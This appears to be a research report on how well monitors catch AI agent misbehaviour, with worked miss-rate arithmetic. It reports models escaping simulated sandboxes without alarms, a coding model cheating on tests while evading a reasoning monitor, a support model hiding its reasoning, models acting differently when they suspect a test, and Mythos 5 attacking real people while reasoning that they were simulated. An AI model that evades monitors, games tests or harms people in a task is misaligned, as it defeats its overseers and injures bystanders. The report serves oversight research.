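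The developers do agree that their newer models are harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and cite Google as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is more challenging to monitor than Google's past models, though its reasoning remains legible. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that OpenAI's tests measure how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains. A drop in that measure lowers *s* in the miss-rate formula for a monitor that relies on text.

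*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models would report their own misbehaviour when given tools for alerting AI or human monitors. On average, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted a report, and none of the most serious ones. Stronger instructions to use the tools produced more reports, but still none of serious misbehaviour.

### AISI's findings of December 2026

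The figures so far come mostly from developers testing their own models. AISI tests models from several developers before release, and in December 2026 it published its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report. Taylor and colleagues write in the report that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网科技 gives these figures:

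| What AISI tested | Newer models | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working | GPT-6 Astra: problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes | About 6 minutes at most |
| Leaving specified content out of the reasoning on request | Better, but hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words | Worse |
| Escaping the weakest simulated sandbox without an alarm | Claude Mythos 5.2: 45% of attempts; a model code-named DERWENT: 32% | Under 15% |

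The first two rows measure abilities that could weaken a CoT monitor, not how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. AISI limits the second finding to cases where someone told the model what to leave out, and gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

The sandbox result is closer to a miss rate, but it also depends on the agent's skill because it counts attempts that both succeeded and set off no alarm. Suppose an older model escapes on 20% of its attempts and a newer one on 60%, and the monitor misses three-quarters of each model's escapes. Unflagged escapes would rise from 15% to 45% of attempts, even though the monitor's miss rate stayed the same. To separate the two effects, AISI would have to divide unflagged escapes by all escapes.

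The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If we include them, about 16% of all runs ended in an unflagged escape (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had also asked the models to escape and tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The result is therefore evidence about what a model could do against a monitor that sees only actions, but not about how often a released model would try.

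The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### When the model suspects a test

A measured miss rate applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves roughly the same way there as in the test. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

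Suspecting a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic's audits examine this link more directly. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the internal readouts connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold score, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

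Recognising that a scenario is artificial could make a model behave better or worse. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse after researchers removed this recognition. But in July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other developers.

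A monitor that read "these people are part of the simulation" might well flag nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as evidence of misalignment even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

Suspicion also limits how much reassurance a clean result can provide. Suppose a monitor catches all of 100 harmful test cases. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The largest *p* for which that chance is still at least 5% is:

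1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The test gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate. When a test finds no misses, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the monitor will face later. Thirty rewordings of one scenario are closer to one case than to thirty. If the model behaved normally in only 4 of the 100 cases because it suspected a test in the other 96, the upper bound for ordinary use would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. That is a pessimistic reading of AISI's 96%, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual. But developers can't choose between 3% and 53% without knowing how much suspicion changes behaviour, which is the estimate cheema asks for.

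### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers could also try to reduce misses by changing what the model writes. Usman Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, using a reward that involves no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. For each prompt, they sampled several chains of thought and the answers that followed. They then compared how probable each answer was after its own reasoning with how probable it was on average across all the sampled reasoning:

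reward = [ln *p*(answer | own reasoning) − ln (average *p*(answer | each reasoning))] ÷ answer length

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict which answer was coming.

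A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage that, the researchers penalised the model when the same chain of thought began to lead to different answers. They also concentrated the training on the least informative chains of thought.

They tried the method on two models whose reasoning had become misleading. One was a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. The other was a customer-support model that denied product defects and had learned, from documents about monitoring, to obscure its reasoning.

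| Model | Misbehaviour, before and after | Detection rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% |
| Customer-support model | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% |

By these figures, undetected cheating by the coding model fell from about 85 in 100 answers to 17. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, since the number would have fallen to 26 even if the monitor had caught the same share of cheats as before. The monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheats. For the customer-support model, undetected denials fell from about 34 in 100 answers about defective products to fewer than 2.

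More text alone did not help much. When the researchers rewarded the coding model just for writing more, its reasoning became about as long as under the full method, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats. Without the penalty against private codes, detection rose to 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%, compared with 3.9% under the full method.

The method also helped with a model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. A monitor read part of its reasoning and predicted whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. A linear probe made the same prediction from the model's activations. Both improved. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, for which guessing gives 50%:

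| Set of harmful requests | Text monitor, before and after | Probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

These experiments used open models much less capable than GPT-6 Astra, and none involved long tasks with many actions. Anwar and colleagues write that extending the method to such tasks would take a lot of computation, because it has to sample and score alternative continuations. They also don't know whether the gains would hold against a model that adapted to avoid detection. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) say in *Loss of Oversight* that training for oversight is at an early stage. The experts they interviewed disagreed about whether its benefits would carry over to deployment.

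### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Developers can run several monitors and respond if any one of them raises an alarm. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of harmful episodes and another misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the second misses 30% of the episodes that got past the first, so together they miss:

0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

If the second monitor misses everything that the first does, they jointly miss 20%, and the second adds nothing. We can't work out the joint miss rate from the individual rates alone. It could be anywhere between 6% and 20%, or even below 6% if each monitor were especially good at catching what the other missed.

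A monitor that reads the chain of thought and a readout like the J-lens probably share some misses, because both need the relevant computation to take verbalizable form. Suppose it never does in 10% of harmful episodes, so *u* is 0.1 and both monitors miss all of those. To have overall miss rates of 20% and 30%, they must miss about 11% and 22% of the remaining episodes. If those other misses are independent, the joint rate is:

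0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.22 ≈ 12%

The combined miss rate of 12% is twice the 6% that fully independent monitors would have, and no improvement to either monitor could bring it below 10%. Adding the readout to the text monitor still cuts misses from 20% to 12% in this example.

The two monitors can also be wrong in the same way. If a model has wrongly concluded that its targets are simulated, it may write "simulation" in its reasoning and have the same concept active internally. The readout would then seem to confirm the excuse.

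In Anwar's experiment, a probe, which doesn't depend on words, was more accurate than the text monitor on all three sets of requests, both before and after training. The probe learned from labelled examples, which may explain its lead, and its higher accuracy doesn't show that it caught the cases the text monitor missed. A probe also covers only what its designers labelled, and people who design several monitors around the same examples can leave the same gap in all of them.

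An action monitor doesn't depend on the model's internal representations, so it can catch a falsified score file whether the model thought about cheating or changed the file out of habit. It is more likely to miss harmful acts that look legitimate.

Action and CoT monitors may still both tend to miss simple acts. In AISI's sandbox test, the action monitor caught nearly all the complicated escapes, so its misses must have been mostly simpler ones. CoT monitors work best when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning. If both do miss short, simple acts more often, their joint miss rate will be higher than a calculation that assumes independence would give, even though they read different evidence.

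Monitors can also fail together if they are built from the same model as the agent, because they may accept the same bad justification that convinced the agent. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

### A rare event among many transcripts

Most of what agents do is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 80% of harmful transcripts with 1% false alarms. For every 10,000 transcripts, it produces on average:

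true alarms: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms are real. Its score is still the 0.79 given earlier, because the score doesn't depend on how common harm is. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one in 12,500 harmless transcripts. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would usually miss more harmful transcripts.

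A second monitor that can also raise an alarm may add false alarms. If each monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate, the pair will produce between 100 and 200 false alarms per 10,000 harmless transcripts, depending on how often both flag the same ones.

A developer can instead have a second, more careful reviewer examine only what the first monitor flags. Suppose that reviewer confirms 90% of real cases and dismisses 99% of false ones. The 100 false alarms fall to about one, but detection also falls from 80% to 72%, because both stages must now catch a harmful transcript. Layered systems such as OpenAI's have to balance these effects. They can run sensitive detectors that use few resources on every transcript and reserve more intensive investigation for a small share, but the later layers cannot catch an episode that the first layer did not flag.

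### Miss rates that nobody has measured

A monitor also misses everything in an episode that it isn't running on. Davies and Bearman describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its CoT monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time. If a monitor covers 90% of an agent's work and misses 20% of the harmful episodes it sees, the overall miss rate is:

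1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

This assumes that harm is equally common in the monitored and unmonitored parts. monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore treat coverage and detection as separate claims, and they want independent evaluators working inside the developer to test both.

Nobody knows how often deployed monitors miss real misbehaviour. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Recorded incidents leave out any that nobody noticed. For simulated attacks we know the right answers, but the mix of harms may differ from that in real use. Audits can find only the missed cases that auditors recognise. AISI writes that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

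No one has published a miss rate for the J-lens on a broad set of harmful acts. Its measured results cover selected audit cases, two models trained to misbehave, and models' awareness of being tested. There is also no general estimate of *u*, or of how it changes as a model practises a harmful trick.

The joint miss rate of text monitors, concept readouts, probes and action monitors is also unknown. Developers have compared reasoning with actions, and researchers have compared probes with readouts, but mostly on different models and tasks. To measure the joint rate, someone would have to run all four on the same harmful episodes and report which episodes each one caught. Researchers could also use these episodes to estimate *u* by changing the relevant representations and checking whether the harmful act still happened.
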